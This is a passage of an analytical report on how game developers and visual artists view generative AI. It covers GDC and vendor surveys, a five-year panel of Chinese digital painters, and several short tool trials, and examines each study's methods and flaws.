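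The report includes a selection of these answers, grouped by what each person had said about the industry. Some of the most hostile come from people who use the tools. The clearest example is the Ukrainian artist who calls AI theft and says they would lose their job if they refused to use it. A marketing manager in Canada is "outspokenly against AI" but tries out marketing ideas on ChatGPT, and admits to being hypocritical. A solo developer in Washington State uses AI because the money would otherwise run out before the game was finished, but won't put any of its output into the game. A business director, also in Washington State, has lost a job to AI and is learning the tools, believing that company heads will always look for ways to save money.

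GDC listed the Canadian manager, the solo developer and the business director under "mixed impact", not "negative", so the 52% under "negative" isn't a count of AI's opponents. Someone can speak out against a technology and still grant that it has done the industry some good, or think it is bad for the industry and not object to using it. A former quality tester in California roughly fits the second description, with an answer that appears under "negative" but praises AI as great at many things and asks people to use it mindfully.

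GDC's editors chose which answers to print, so the printed answers show that some users object but not how many. The survey's one other clue is the share of respondents whose companies require them to use generative AI, which was 2% in the 2024 report, 4% in 2025 and 6% in January 2026. If all of the 6% comply, they make up a sixth of the users, though many of them may be happy with the rule. GamesRadar+ reports that in November a small group told GDC that they don't want to use generative AI at work but have to.

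Only a tenth of the November respondents opposed all use of generative AI, although 55% thought it was bad for the industry. Such opposition may be getting rarer, but the January figure came from machine-sorted written answers and may not be comparable with November's.

### What people use it for

Users and objectors are often thinking of different things when they talk about AI. In January 2026, 36% of respondents used AI. Most of these users did research and brainstorming with it, 47% used it for emails and other daily tasks, and 47% for help with code. Fewer used it to generate assets (19%) or for features that players see (5%), which is about 7% and 2% of all respondents. Nearly three quarters of users work with ChatGPT, while 17% use the image generator Midjourney.

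Most hands-on experience with generative AI in the industry is therefore with chatbots. A designer can learn from it that ChatGPT is good at summarising long documents and unreliable about facts, but she learns little about whether a generated character belongs in a game. If using a tool mainly changes opinions about that tool, there is no reason to expect a 36% usage rate to soften opinions about AI art.

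In the November figures, 8% of users made production art or final game assets, down from 19% for "asset generation". The drop may be mostly due to GDC's change of label, because "asset generation" also covers rough placeholders that never reach the player.

In November, several respondents worried that relying on generative AI erodes professional skill, a concern GDC described as new. Unlike the other objections, this one can come from using the tool, when people notice that they now struggle with something they used to do without help. It is the most plausible reason in these surveys why using generative AI could lead people to dislike it. GDC has not said whether the people who raised it were users, and some may have been thinking of their junior colleagues.

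### Layoffs as a rival explanation

Opinion of AI fell while the industry was laying off staff. The share of developers who said they had lost their jobs in the past year was 7% in the 2024 report, 11% in 2025 and 17% in January 2026, when the share over two years was 28%. *遊戲開發者大會報告：三分之一從業人員遭裁 AI 應用衝擊勞動市場* (林, 2026) reports that the two-year figure reached 34% in November. Of those layoffs, 68% came in the latest twelve months, so about 23% of respondents were laid off in that year. In the same survey, 21% of respondents were out of work.

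People who see colleagues laid off while their bosses praise AI have a reason to dislike it, however well they know it. The pattern across jobs fits this explanation about as well as any other. In January 2026, game designers and writers reported the most layoffs in the past year (20%) and were among the most negative about AI. People in business operations and services reported the fewest (8%) and were among the most favourable.

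But people who lost their own jobs don't seem to have driven the change. GDC's 2025 report found that developers who had lost a job in the past year were no more likely than others to have concerns about generative AI. In the following year's survey, even if all of the 28% who had lost jobs had turned against AI and everyone else had stayed at the previous year's 30%, the total would have been just under 50%. Since the 28% were surely not unanimous, people who kept their jobs must have become more negative too.

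The remaining explanation is broader, that layoffs frighten everyone, including people who keep their jobs. Four surveys can't separate this effect from other causes, because nearly everything connected with AI also grew between 2023 and 2026. Companies rarely blamed AI for the layoffs. Among respondents affected by layoffs, only about 6% said the company gave automation or AI as a reason, compared with 43% for restructuring. Workers were more willing to blame AI. When GDC asked them to explain the layoffs in their own words, their answers included the adoption of AI tools, mismanagement, greed and unrealistic expectations.

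### Surveys paid for by companies that sell the tools

Google sells AI models and computing to game studios, and in June and July 2025 its cloud division had the pollster Harris survey 615 game developers in the United States, South Korea, Norway, Finland and Sweden. Google Cloud's *How developers are using generative AI* reports that 90% of them used AI in their work, 95% said it reduces repetitive tasks and 94% said it drives innovation. GDC's 2025 and January 2026 reports, published before and after the Harris survey, both put personal use at 36%, so timing doesn't explain the difference.

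Geography explains some of the gap between GDC's results and Google's. GDC's earlier *What do Game Developers want from Generative AI?* puts use at 70% of studios in East Asia and 42% of developers in North America. GDC's respondents come mostly from North America and Western Europe. In the November 2026 survey, 44% of people outside the United States used AI, which implies about 38% inside it. But both figures are far below Google's 90%, and Google's sample also included Americans.

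Studio size probably doesn't explain why Google's figure is higher than GDC's. WN Hub's *Study* (2025) reports that Google's respondents worked mainly in large studios. But GDC's 2024 report found that developers at big-budget and mid-sized studios used generative AI less (21%) than developers at independent ones (37%). If that still held in 2025, a sample mainly from large studios should have produced a lower figure than GDC's.

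Google's looser meaning of "AI" may account for more of the gap between its survey and GDC's. Google reports that 87% of its respondents use AI agents, and its list of what the agents do includes adapting a game's difficulty to the player, balancing the rules and moderating players' messages. Game programmers automated all of these long before generative AI existed. A developer whose game has always become easier when the player keeps dying could truthfully report this use, and would then count as an AI user in Google's survey but perhaps not in GDC's.

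Neither survey's respondents are a random sample. According to Google's method note, Harris did not weight the data, which represent only the people who completed the survey. More than half of GDC's respondents have attended its conference, and over 1,600 cared enough about AI to write a comment.

The gap in approval is smaller than it looks, because the questions are about different things. Google's main figures concern AI's effect on particular tasks and problems, while GDC asks about its effect on the whole industry. The Ukrainian artist could agree with Google's respondents that AI cuts repetitive work and with GDC's that it harms the trade. Among Google's respondents, 63% also had concerns about data ownership, including intellectual property. Their agreement that AI drives innovation is harder to reconcile with GDC's results, and on that point the two samples probably do disagree.

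Unity, which sells AI tools and one of the two leading game engines (the software on which developers build games), has published similar figures. Its 2024 study found that just under two thirds of developers had adopted AI tools, according to the trade site Game Developer. Some of the data on generative AI came from 7,062 people who had signed up to test Sentis, Unity's own AI product, and who could therefore be expected to use AI.

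The *2026 Unity Game Development Report* (Axler, 2026) has more modest figures. It draws on 300 developers supplied by the survey company Cint. They mainly used AI for help with code (62%) and for writing or narrative work (44%), and 73% named greater efficiency as a benefit. Axler adds that studios are concentrating on behind-the-scenes tools to avoid controversial generative workflows and "fatigue among creative teams". Unity hopes to sell AI to those teams, so it has little reason to invent their fatigue.

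Surveys can find high AI use even without a sponsor that has something to sell. VGC's *Report finds that 94% of studios use AI* (2026) describes a research firm's confidential interviews with 101 senior studio leaders. More than half of the leaders said that AI isn't deeply embedded in production. A studio counts as a user even if only a few of its people use AI, so the share of studios using AI will nearly always exceed the share of workers using it. GDC's January survey shows a smaller gap of the same kind, with 52% of respondents saying that their companies use the tools and 36% saying that they use them personally.

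An industry body in Japan found that over 85% of the country's game developers use AI (Haddick, 2026, *Over 85 Percent Of Japanese Game Developers Are Using AI*). They use it mainly for debugging, though some also use it to make in-game assets. Many developers would gladly hand over debugging, and some people who wrote to GDC accepted AI for code but rejected it for art. An industry could therefore reach 85% use without many of its artists changing their minds about AI.

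## The same Chinese painters questioned every year from 2021 to 2025

*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* reports on 17 digital painters whom Yibo Meng, Ruiqi Chen and three colleagues recruited through Chinese social media in 2021 and questioned every year until 2025. Because the same people were questioned each time, the study can show whether individual artists changed their minds, which the yearly game surveys cannot. Digital painters make two-dimensional pictures in programs such as Photoshop or Procreate. Most of the 17 worked in illustration, game art, animation or concept design (working out how the characters and places of a game or film should look). Eleven were professionals at game studios, publishers or design firms, and six were hobbyists.

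Each year the painters rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with the same twelve statements, then talked to the researchers by video about their past year with AI. They received 40 yuan a year, about six dollars. A second paper, *Where Does the Human End?* by Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), uses the interviews rather than the questionnaire to follow individual painters.

| Average score, 0 to 10 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
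|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive attitude to using AI in creative work | 2.18 | 1.20 | 5.07 | 8.07 | 7.57 |
| Knows how generative AI works | 2.82 | 4.00 | – | 7.36 | 7.57 |
| Uses it frequently in creative work | 0.06 | 1.33 | – | – | – |
| AI can reproduce some artistic style | – | 0.33 | 2.73 | 6.43 | – |
| AI may make artworks more alike | – | 7.40 | 5.13 | 2.57 | – |
| Copyright and authorship of AI works need clarifying | 7.82 | 8.40 | 9.07 | 9.57 | 9.57 |
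| Painters taking part | 17 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 |

A dash marks a year for which the paper's text gives no average.

### 2022: more knowledge and a lower opinion

Between 2021 and 2022, the painters learned more about generative AI and used it more, but their overall attitude toward it fell by about a point. Their willingness to spend time learning the tools also fell, from 2.29 to 1.73.

A fall of one point is modest when individual answers typically lay about one and a half points from the average, and the researchers ran no significance tests. Two of the 17 painters took no part in 2022, but their absence cannot explain the whole fall. Even if those two were as keen as the published spread of scores allows, the other 15 must have averaged about 1.6 in 2021. The average among those 15 therefore fell by between 0.4 and 1.3 points.

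GDC believed it saw this pattern among game professionals, but hands-on use can't explain much of it here. An average of 1.33 on a ten-point scale means most painters had barely touched the tools. In interviews they talked mainly about pictures other people were posting. P1 (the papers number the painters P1 to P17) had been curious in 2021. A year later she had tried AI again, found it worse, and complained that "everyone is posting AI art everywhere". P12, a hobbyist, said it felt "like an insult to years of training" when people called these pictures creative.

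The objections also changed in kind. In 2021 P5, an animator, spent an afternoon with a couple of apps and found that they got proportions wrong and seemed to be guessing at what she wanted, which are faults a better model could fix. In 2022 she raised an objection that better pictures wouldn't answer. She said the real problem was that AI has observed nothing, whereas she bases her drawing of a forest on a place where she has been. Other painters worried about their names and their income. P14 asked what her signature still meant if people couldn't tell her work from AI's, and P2, an illustrator, said that AI which borrowed from her drawings without asking was "stealing my future opportunities".

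Part of the fall in scores may be the painters' first judgment of a new kind of software. According to Meng and colleagues, "generative AI" in 2021 mostly meant apps that turned a photograph into a cartoon or an oil painting, and retouching features such as Photoshop's Neural Filters. Generators that make a picture of whatever the user describes reached the wider public in 2022. The mere-exposure effect would have predicted higher scores after that year's surge in AI pictures, but it concerns repeated exposure to the same thing, and the painters were rating different software under the same name.

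### Why opinion rose in 2023 and 2024

Over the next two years the overall attitude rose from 1.20 to 8.07. This increase is about five times the typical distance between one painter and the average, so it is clear without a significance test.

One cause was that the pictures got better. In 2022 hardly any painter agreed that AI could reproduce artistic style, but by 2024 most did. P6, who makes game art for a large company, saved AI-generated comic characters on her phone in 2023 because she liked their colours and could use them as references. P11, a concept designer, said the same year that many AI pictures were hard to tell from human ones unless somebody disclosed the use of AI. The researchers also counted insults such as "ugly" and "trash", which came up 155 times in the 2022 interviews, 34 times in 2023 and almost never in 2024. The 2026 paper rightly gives this count less weight,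 because the number of interviews, their length and the painters' vocabulary changed from year to year.

Speed mattered more to the professionals. P2, who had spoken of theft in 2022, was making background pictures with AI by 2024 and called it extremely convenient. P15, a graphic designer, gave the AI a general idea and showed the client the rough sketch it produced, so he didn't have to draw one himself. So far, this is what the technology acceptance model would predict.

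The model fits P10 less well. In 2022 colleagues kept sending AI drafts to a group chat, and he felt out of touch if he ignored them. By 2024 he worked in game art at a large company. "Even if I don't like AI art, I have no choice," he said, because his colleagues were already using it and AI finished in a minute what took him ten days. He still believed that his own work looked better. His reluctant adoption began with peer pressure, before any employer required him to use AI.

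Clients' attitudes changed as well. One painter said in 2024 that a client had asked, almost in passing, whether the team used AI for concept sketches. The client took it for granted, although the team was still arguing about it. P11 noticed in 2023 that people in her group who had laughed at AI drawings a year earlier now posted them casually.

This reluctance is hard to see in the questionnaire scores. The 2024 scores are so close together that at most one of the 14 painters can have rated their overall attitude 5 or lower. Yet P10 was using AI because he saw no choice, and the 2026 paper describes the hobbyists as still free to be sceptical or selective that year. The statement the painters rated was only that, on the whole, they felt positive about using AI in creative work. Someone who dislikes AI pictures but finds AI practical for backgrounds could give that a 7. The average of 8.07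 is therefore good evidence that the painters had accepted AI as a working tool, but weaker evidence that they had come to like it.

### 2025: flat pay, fewer jobs and tired eyes

In 2025 the overall attitude slipped to 7.57. The same 14 painters answered in both years, so changes in who took part don't affect the comparison. But the drop amounts to only seven points in total, and one very disappointed painter could account for all of it. The spread of scores changed more clearly, growing by half. This looks more like the start of disagreement among the painters than the stage of stabilisation described in the first paper.

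The interviews were much gloomier than the scores. Five of the 14 painters reported lower pay, fewer opportunities or unemployment. P2 used to finish one concept drawing a week, which made her one of the fastest at her company. With AI she could make three or more a day, but for almost the same money, and clients asked for extra rounds of changes because she was fast anyway. Assuming a five-day week, she earned roughly a fifteenth as much per drawing. She said the tool did everything a tool should do but left her no better off.

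In 2022, P8 made game art at a large company and thought he was safe because his studio depended on composition, mood and consistent storytelling, which he believed AI could not match. By 2025 he had left, and said he now understood that AI could do in three minutes what had taken him a month. He had earned about 7,000 yuan, and people he knew who were still in the industry were being offered half that, with the expectation that AI would make up the difference.

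Six painters were tired of how AI pictures look, though they no longer complained that the pictures were bad. P13, a hobbyist, found them "too perfect in a way that feels unsettling", and P9 said that after a while they all start to look the same. P9 had angrily called AI pictures cold in 2022, but in 2025 she sounded worn out. This fatigue comes from too much exposure to AI pictures, so familiarity can lower opinion after raising it. Zajonc's curve levels off but does not fall.

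Relations between painters suffered too. Four of the 14 described communities that had split between people who reject AI and people who embrace it. P14 had friends on both sides and felt caught between them. P9 muted three or four group chats where people showed off their latest pictures in the morning and someone was raging about the death of the industry by the afternoon.

Most of the painters who came to terms with AI did so by keeping part of the work for themselves. Two said they would use AI only for early ideas. P14 draws the sketch by hand, lets AI lay down the base colours (where she always used to get stuck), then corrects what looks wrong and finishes the details herself. P6 uses AI for backgrounds and colour references but never for a character's face, because "the face is where everything lives". Meng and colleagues call this way of dividing tasks, responsibility and credit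 between a person and a machine "agency partitioning", and they found that painters changed the division from year to year. Some could not find a part to keep. P4, a design student who had dismissed AI pictures as "visual gibberish" in 2022, went through composition, colour, line and character design in 2025 and could no longer say what he contributed. He said he wasn't even angry: "I just don't know where I fit."

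The questionnaire scores reflected little of this. Fear that AI makes artworks alike had fallen to 2.57 in 2024 and stayed about as low in 2025, although six painters were complaining of monotony. Worry about shrinking demand also stayed low. An average can hide a badly affected minority. If five painters rated their worry about demand at 8 and the other nine at 1, the average would be 3.5. The statement on sameness is also about what using AI may do to artworks, and a painter who draws every face by hand may consider her own style safe while being bored by other people's pictures.

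### The copyright concern

Agreement that the copyright and authorship of AI-generated works need clarifying rose from 7.82 out of 10 in 2021 to 9.57 in 2024 and stayed there, increasing even in the year when the painters' enthusiasm for AI fell. Given that average and spread, eight of the 14 painters must have given a 10 and the other six a 9. All of them therefore agreed that the legal questions remained open in 2024, when they were most enthusiastic about AI.

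The statement, however, concerns the rights in works that AI generates, which isn't quite the same as the objection to training data. An illustrator could give it a 10 because she wants to own the pictures she makes with AI, or because she wants the companies to pay for training on her work. In the 2022 interviews, P7 asked whether he would still own anything if someone trained a model on his pictures. In 2023 and 2024 the painters also wanted to know who owned AI-assisted work for a client and how to credit it. By 2025 the concern had merged with the question of which parts of a picture were still theirs. Chinese courts ruled on the copyright of AI-generated pictures in 2023 and 2024, which may have helped keep the issue in painters' minds.

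Every year's interview guide included questions about whether it is unethical to train models on data without authorisation and whether artists should decide if their work is used. Neither paper's findings give a yearly count of the answers, which would have shown directly whether the objection survives years of use. The painters' general concern about rights did survive, which is consistent with the survey of writers, where most advanced users still worry about training without permission. But the published figures don't show whether P2, who spoke of theft in 2022 and found AI very convenient in 2024, had changed her mind about the theft.

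### Professionals and hobbyists

By 2025 the professionals' overall attitude averaged close to 8 and the hobbyists' around 6. Professionals were also less worried about falling demand for artists (about 2.5, compared with nearly 4 for hobbyists). The researchers suggest that professionals adapted faster because they faced pressure from deadlines, clients and colleagues, while hobbyists could refuse to use AI without losing money.

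The comparison covers only eight people, five professionals and three hobbyists. The researchers kept only painters who had answered every year and whose status had stayed the same, which excluded every professional who stopped working professionally. Of the 11 painters who were professionals in 2021, ten have an entry for 2023, and three of those ten (P7, P8 and P9) were no longer working professionally by then. P9 had drawn for animation at a large company and came back in 2024 as an illustrator for a small one. P7 and P8 had not come back by 2025. The papers don't report that any of the three lost their work because of AI. But the five professionals who kept their jobs through all five years will be less worried about demand than professionals in general, and probably better disposed towards AI.

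The hobbyists had no clients or production deadlines and used the tools more selectively, yet their attitude also improved a lot. The text gives no separate figure for them in 2022, but the whole group averaged 1.20 that year and the hobbyists tended to score lower than the professionals. Their scores probably rose by about five points, compared with six or seven for the professionals. If so, most of the change came from something both groups shared, such as better pictures or a friendlier mood among painters, and pressure at work added a point or two. This is only a hint, because there were just three hobbyists.

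### What following the same people adds

Unlike the one-off surveys, this study recorded what the painters thought of AI before they used it. In 2021 only one of the 17 reported any use of AI in creative work, and she gave it a 1 out of 10. The painters' opinion of it was low then, so those who thought well of it in 2024 can't have taken it up because they already liked it. That selection effect could account for the whole gap between users and non-users among writers, but it can't account for a six-point rise among people who started out opposed.

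A rise like this can easily appear because the people studied are different, even if nobody's attitude has changed. *Examining the Trajectory of Early Professionals' use of Generative AI* (Boucher, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a summer programme in Massachusetts in which about 25 interns a year make mobile games in teams. The 2023 interns resisted generative AI, and none of their published games contained AI art. In 2024 every team used it, and many of the finished games contained AI pictures. But the 2023 interns came mainly from American colleges and had two or three artists in each of six teams, whereas the 2024 interns came from schools in the United Arab Emirates, had less experience, and had only two or three trained artists in total. Those few artists disliked AI as much as the 2023 artists had. One refused to change some artwork, and the team's producer had to use an AI placeholder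 until the day before launch.

The direction of change in the painters' attitudes also depends on which years one compares. Their answers for 2021 and 2022 support GDC's view that people like AI less as they learn more about it, but their answers for 2022 and 2024 support the finding among writers that those who use AI more think better of it.

Questioning the same painters every year also records their opinions before memory can change them. In 2025, P8 might well have said that he had always seen it coming, but the 2022 record shows that he felt secure. Without such a record, researchers depend on recollection, as Sanchez, Dzhimova and colleagues (2026) did in *Artists on a Decade of AI Evolution*. They interviewed 30 artists who had been making art with machine learning since before 2020, often by training small models on pictures they had collected themselves. These artists are among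 the most experienced users of AI in any art, and many find the big new models narrower in style and harder to adapt to their purposes, which is valuable evidence against the idea that experience leads to approval. But they were interviewed only once, looking back, and some may remember the early tools more fondly than they felt about them at the time.

### What it cannot separate

Between 2022 and 2024, the painters' use of AI, the quality of the models, clients' expectations and colleagues' habits all changed together, and any of these could have raised the scores. The researchers say they did not separate the painters' change of attitude from the improvement in the tools. They also had no comparison group of painters who avoided AI, and by 2024 such a group would have been hard to find in a trade where clients assumed everybody used it.

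The scores at least rule out a simple effect of use, since opinion fell when use first rose and climbed afterwards. The researchers could run a better test with the data they already have, by checking whether the painters whose use grew most were also those whose opinion improved most. The first paper charts each painter's scores but does not make this comparison. Even a strong link would not show which came first, because a painter who starts to like the pictures will use the tool more.

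The yearly interviews may themselves have contributed to the thoughtful tone of the painters' 2025 answers, including their careful rules about sketches and faces. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that repeated interviews can shape what people say about how they have changed, and few painters outside the study explain to two researchers every year what AI means for their work.

China's market also matters, because studios there produce illustrations for mobile games, web novels and online comics at high speed, which makes weekly output a visible measure of a painter's worth. The Chinese painters' average of 7.57 contrasts sharply with the views of the American artists surveyed by Jiang and colleagues, 99% of whom dislike generative AI. Recruitment must explain part of the difference, because the Chinese painters had to agree to five years of questions about AI. Employment may explain another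 part, since P10 kept using AI under pressure that a self-employed painter might have resisted.

### Errors in the published study

The first paper's text undercounts the painters in the last three years. It gives 14 for 2023 and 13 for both 2024 and 2025, but the paper's appendix lists 15, 14 and 14, and the 2026 paper confirms the appendix numbers. The averages also fit the appendix. Thirteen whole-number scores can't average 8.07, because a total of 104 gives 8.00 and a total of 105 gives 8.08, but 14 scores that add up to 113 do. The 2023 averages likewise fit 15 painters and not 14. The 2026 paper adds that 13 painters took part in all five years, which may be where the 13 came from. The error doesn't change the averages.

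The table of participants also lists P8 as lost to "attrition after 2022", although the paper quotes him in 2025. According to the 2026 paper, he had left company work, so "attrition" probably refers to his leaving the profession, not the study.

The quotations are a more serious problem, because several painters say noticeably different things in the two papers. In the first, P8 says in 2025 that his boss won't pay him 7,000 yuan any more, though he had been out of professional work for at least two years. In the second, he recalls his old salary and talks about other people's offers. The first paper attributes the remark about clients who expect AI to P7, who had no clients at the time. The second attributes it to P6, which makes more sense. Translation from Mandarin can explain different wording but not a different speaker, so the quotations are best read as the gist of what someone in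 the group said.

Two of the twelve statements were also badly worded. One asked painters to agree or disagree that they had a general view, "either favorable or skeptical", of where AI-assisted art is heading. A convinced sceptic should agree with that as strongly as a convinced enthusiast, yet the first paper treats a fall from 2.06 to 0.93 as a darker outlook. The other statement was that using AI does not necessarily make artists more competitive. The paper treats agreement as worry about competition, but it could equally mean that a painter sees no need to worry about rivals who use AI. The main pattern rests on the overall attitude score, which does not have this problem.

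### Other studies that return to the same people

Few other studies question the same creative workers repeatedly. *AI as an Artist?* (Latikka, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 828 Finns twice about the use of AI in art, but they were members of the public. For *Designing for Learning with Generative AI is a Wicked Problem* (2025), researchers interviewed each of 14 students in a creative media course four times during one semester. The paper analyses only two of the students, both beginners, whom the researchers picked because their accounts were the most detailed.

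The one large panel that includes working artists is the Gallup Workplace Panel in the United States. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) uses its answers from 2023 to 2025 to examine how job satisfaction and burnout change when people's use of AI changes. Neither measures opinions of AI, since somebody can be content at work and still think the technology is theft. But the study follows the same people over time, which the surveys of users and non-users do not.

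Makridis first compared frequent users of AI with everyone else and found that frequent users were more satisfied with their jobs but also more burned out. He then compared each person only with themselves at other times, which removes the effect of anything constant about them, such as temperament or a demanding profession. He reports in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), his summary of the research, that much of the link between AI use and these feelings then faded. On average, taking up AI made little difference to how people felt about their work, though artists' responses varied. A good part of the original difference came from the kinds of people and jobs in which heavy use is common. This may also be true of the gap in attitudes among writers.

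The research is also relevant to the painters' complaints about pay. Makridis ranked artistic occupations by exposure, the share of their tasks that language models could do or help with, and compared how they fared after ChatGPT appeared. Exposure ranged from about 0.70 for composers and music directors to 0.04 for dancers. Earnings in the more exposed occupations did not fall relative to the others, though employment grew more slowly in some of them in 2023. Working hours rose from 2022 and were still higher in 2024, as Makridis writes for Gallup in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*.

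More hours without a matching rise in pay is close to what P2 described, and Makridis suggests that artists may be doing more rounds of work for the same average income. The two studies differ on wages, but they cover different countries and years. The American earnings figures end in 2024, when the Chinese painters were also most content, and the painters' accounts of halved offers and lost jobs date from 2025.

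## Studies in which artists try a tool and then give their opinion

The Chinese painters' tools, clients and colleagues changed at the same time as their opinions. Trials keep most of those conditions fixed, so better models or friendlier colleagues can't explain what the artists say. Researchers give everyone the same tool for about the same time and ask for opinions afterwards, and sometimes beforehand too. But most sessions are short, and the researchers have often built the tool themselves.

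### Feedback on the artist's own drawing

Artly is a web app that comments on artists' drawings but doesn't draw for them. In *Artly* (Rajabli, Wiethoff and Zhang, 2026), 38 digital artists tried the app online for about half an hour, each with an illustration they were already working on. The artist uploads the drawing and collects reference pictures, which the app uses to suggest tags for the style the artist wants, such as "warm tones". A language model uses these tags to comment on the drawing's anatomy, perspective, composition, rendering and colour, and lists steps for fixing a fault if asked. The app also contains video tutorials and brushes by Rajabli, a digital artist with more than 250,000 followers.

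The participants were 22 years old on average. Most had at least three years' experience, but only three rated their own skill as professional. Before trying the app, 22 of the 38 described themselves as concerned or very concerned about AI's impact on the art industry. Afterwards, the researchers asked them to explain in writing why their attitude had or hadn't changed. Twenty said they had reconsidered it, most of them because it had never occurred to them that AI could support artists. One had always thought that AI "would just steal". Eleven said that tools like Artly don't address their main concerns, especially copyright infringement and the replacement of artists. Three discussed both sides.

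Half the group reconsidering after half an hour is a large effect, if it is real. But the researchers had no earlier rating of the same attitude for comparison, and the scale they used afterwards didn't show which way attitudes had changed. It asked participants how far they agreed that their attitude towards AI as a supporting tool in the art industry "has changed". Someone who had become more hostile should agree as strongly as someone who had become more favourable, and someone who had liked AI all along should disagree. The written answers do show a direction, but they came from people whom Rajabli and his colleagues had recruited among his own followers. These people had just used their teacher's app, which includes his tutorials, so they had a reason to be kind. Rajabli and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured Artly.

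The group of twenty also includes people whose change of mind was narrow. One self-rated professional wrote that AI could be a helpful tool, but that this "just applies to Artly", and found the feedback vague and too basic. Only three participants, two of the three professionals and one advanced artist, plainly called the feedback unhelpful. Artly ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might serve professionals better. The researchers suspect that the harder problem is conveying an experienced artist's very specific intentions to the software at all.

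The trial had two versions of the app, so it could have been a proper experiment on image generation. Eighteen people got a version without image generation, and twenty got one that could also generate variations of their drawing as references. But only eight of the twenty used the generator, and the researchers compared those eight with everyone else. Because the eight had chosen to use it, this comparison reintroduces the selection effect. They were slightly less likely than the others to report a change of attitude.

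The two groups were also very different from the start. In the group with the generator, 17 of 20 were concerned or very concerned about AI in art, compared with 5 of 18 in the other. Random assignment would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries, and the researchers don't describe their assignment as random. Another possible cause is that participants watched a video about their version of the app before filling in the background questionnaire. If the question about concern was in that questionnaire, seeing an image generator demonstrated may have been enough to worry them.

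### A chatbot that plays the artist's characters

In *ORIBA*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) present a chatbot of the same name that also leaves the drawing to the artist. It is for artists who draw "original characters", invented figures with their own looks and life stories, which they develop mainly for themselves and share online. The artist describes a character and gives some sample dialogue, and the chatbot, which runs on GPT-4, answers as that character. Before each reply it also prints what the character notices, feels and thinks of the speaker, and how the character moves. Fourteen artists talked to their characters for at least 40 minutes. One continued for three hours, and seven later made new pictures inspired by the conversation.

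Before they began, the artists rated their attitude to two kinds of AI from 1 to 5. Text chatbots averaged 4.07 and image generators 3.07. No one rated chatbots below 3, while ratings of image generators ranged from 1 to 5. The artists said they knew image generators slightly better than chatbots (2.64 against 2.43), so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the lower score.

A likely explanation is that artists mind AI most when it does their own craft. Someone who draws for pleasure gives up little by letting software write a character's lines, and several of the ORIBA artists saw the chatbot as a source of ideas for pictures they would draw themselves. Writers can feel the same way about text. *Visual Story-Writing* (2024) tested a tool for revising stories through diagrams, and one experienced writer in the trial said "I write because I want to" and didn't want a system deciding what to express.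 The paper also warns that writers' strong opinions about AI may have biased its results, so opinions of AI may shape opinions of a tool as well as the other way round.

The one-point gap between chatbots and image generators probably overstates the difference among artists in general. These fourteen had answered an advertisement for a study with a chatbot, and artists who dislike chatbots had little reason to apply. Besides competing more with artists, image generators learned from pictures by artists like these, while chatbots learned mostly from other people's writing. One participant objected to the unauthorised images in AI pictures, and another said she would not change her opinion of such pictures until the questions of authorship were resolved. An image generator trained only on licensed pictures would help to separate the effect of competition from that of training data, because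 it would compete with artists just as much without using their work unpaid.

The artists' average rating of text chatbots was 4.07 on a five-point scale before the conversations and 6.07 afterwards, on a scale that apparently ran to 7. Those scores lie 77% and 85% of the way up their scales, so the rise is about 0.3 points on the original scale, or half the typical distance between one artist's rating and the average. Even this conversion is rough, because people don't stretch their answers in exact proportion when a scale gets longer. Sun and colleagues discuss no second rating of image generators, so it is unclear whether any of the artists' goodwill towards ORIBA extended to them.

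### Professional artists and laypeople with the same image generator

Artists tend to be especially critical of image generators, but in the Artly and ORIBA trials, only eight of the 52 participants used one. In *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025) gave an image generator to 50 professional visual artists and 49 laypeople. The artists had worked in the field for 22 years on average, and the laypeople had similar levels of education and the same share of native English speakers.

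Each participant saw eight pictures, one at a time. For the first four, they tried to make the generator copy the picture as closely as possible. For the other four, they tried to get something as different as possible, but their request had to begin with words that described the original. They had two minutes and 30 words for each request. The generator, a version of Stable Diffusion, then returned four pictures, and participants had 30 seconds to pick the best. The session took about 18 minutes.

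A program scored the results, so no judge's taste came into it. CLIP, a model that turns a picture into a long list of numbers, gives similar lists to pictures that look alike or show similar things. If *a* is the list for the original and *b* the list for the new picture, the score is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The score is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the lengths of the lists. Two identical pictures score 1. A high score is good if the goal is to copy a picture and bad if the goal is to make something different.

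The artists did better than laypeople both at copying a picture and at making one that differed from the original. Laypeople scored 0.03 lower at copying, where the baseline was about 0.90, and their pictures stayed 0.02 closer to the original in the other task. These gaps are statistically significant but small. Whether someone was an artist explained about 3% of the variation in copying and 1% in the other task. For comparison, the language model GPT-4o also wrote prompts. It copied about as well as the artists and on average strayed further from the originals, though people made the best individual pictures.

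At the end, the researchers invited comments and had GPT-4o sort the 96 usable ones by their attitude to AI. It classed 27 laypeople (55% to 59%) and 9 artists (18% or 19%) as positive. The shares are ranges because three comments were missing. The artists had also written more prompts for generative AI before the experiment (1.68 against 1.04 on a scale from 0 to 3), so the group with more practice and skill was much less favourable. If ease of use mattered most to artists, one would expect the reverse.

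The way participants were recruited probably exaggerates the contrast between artists and laypeople. The artists came through the researchers' own contacts and the laypeople from Prolific, whose users tend to favour AI. Some people commented on generative AI in general and others on the generator they had just used. Many in both groups found the experiment unusually entertaining, and a layperson who wrote that it was fun could be counted as positive about AI. Since nobody gave an opinion beforehand, the comments can't show whether those 18 minutes changed anyone's attitude. Eisenmann and colleagues set out to measure skill, and attitudes were a side question.

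### Trials that ask about change

In *Hybrid Cinematography*, working professionals rated the same thing before and after use. The trial concerned generative reshooting, in which a model recreates a filmed shot as if the camera had moved differently. The model has to invent whatever the camera never saw, such as the far side of an actor's face. The researchers built an app that shows film crews which parts the model would invent while they are still on set, so they can change the camera move, film the missing piece or accept the invention.

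In *Hybrid Cinematography* (2026), seven filmmakers with four to fifteen years' experience tried an app for up to an hour. They rated how comfortable they were with letting a model change the camera movement in footage they had shot. Every participant's rating rose, and the median went from 4 to 6 out of 7. If ratings were as likely to fall as to rise, all seven would rise only once in 128 such trials, so something about the session raised them. The study had no control group, so the cause could have been the app, its novelty or politeness towards the people who had built it. Six of the seven attributed the increase to feeling informed and in control.

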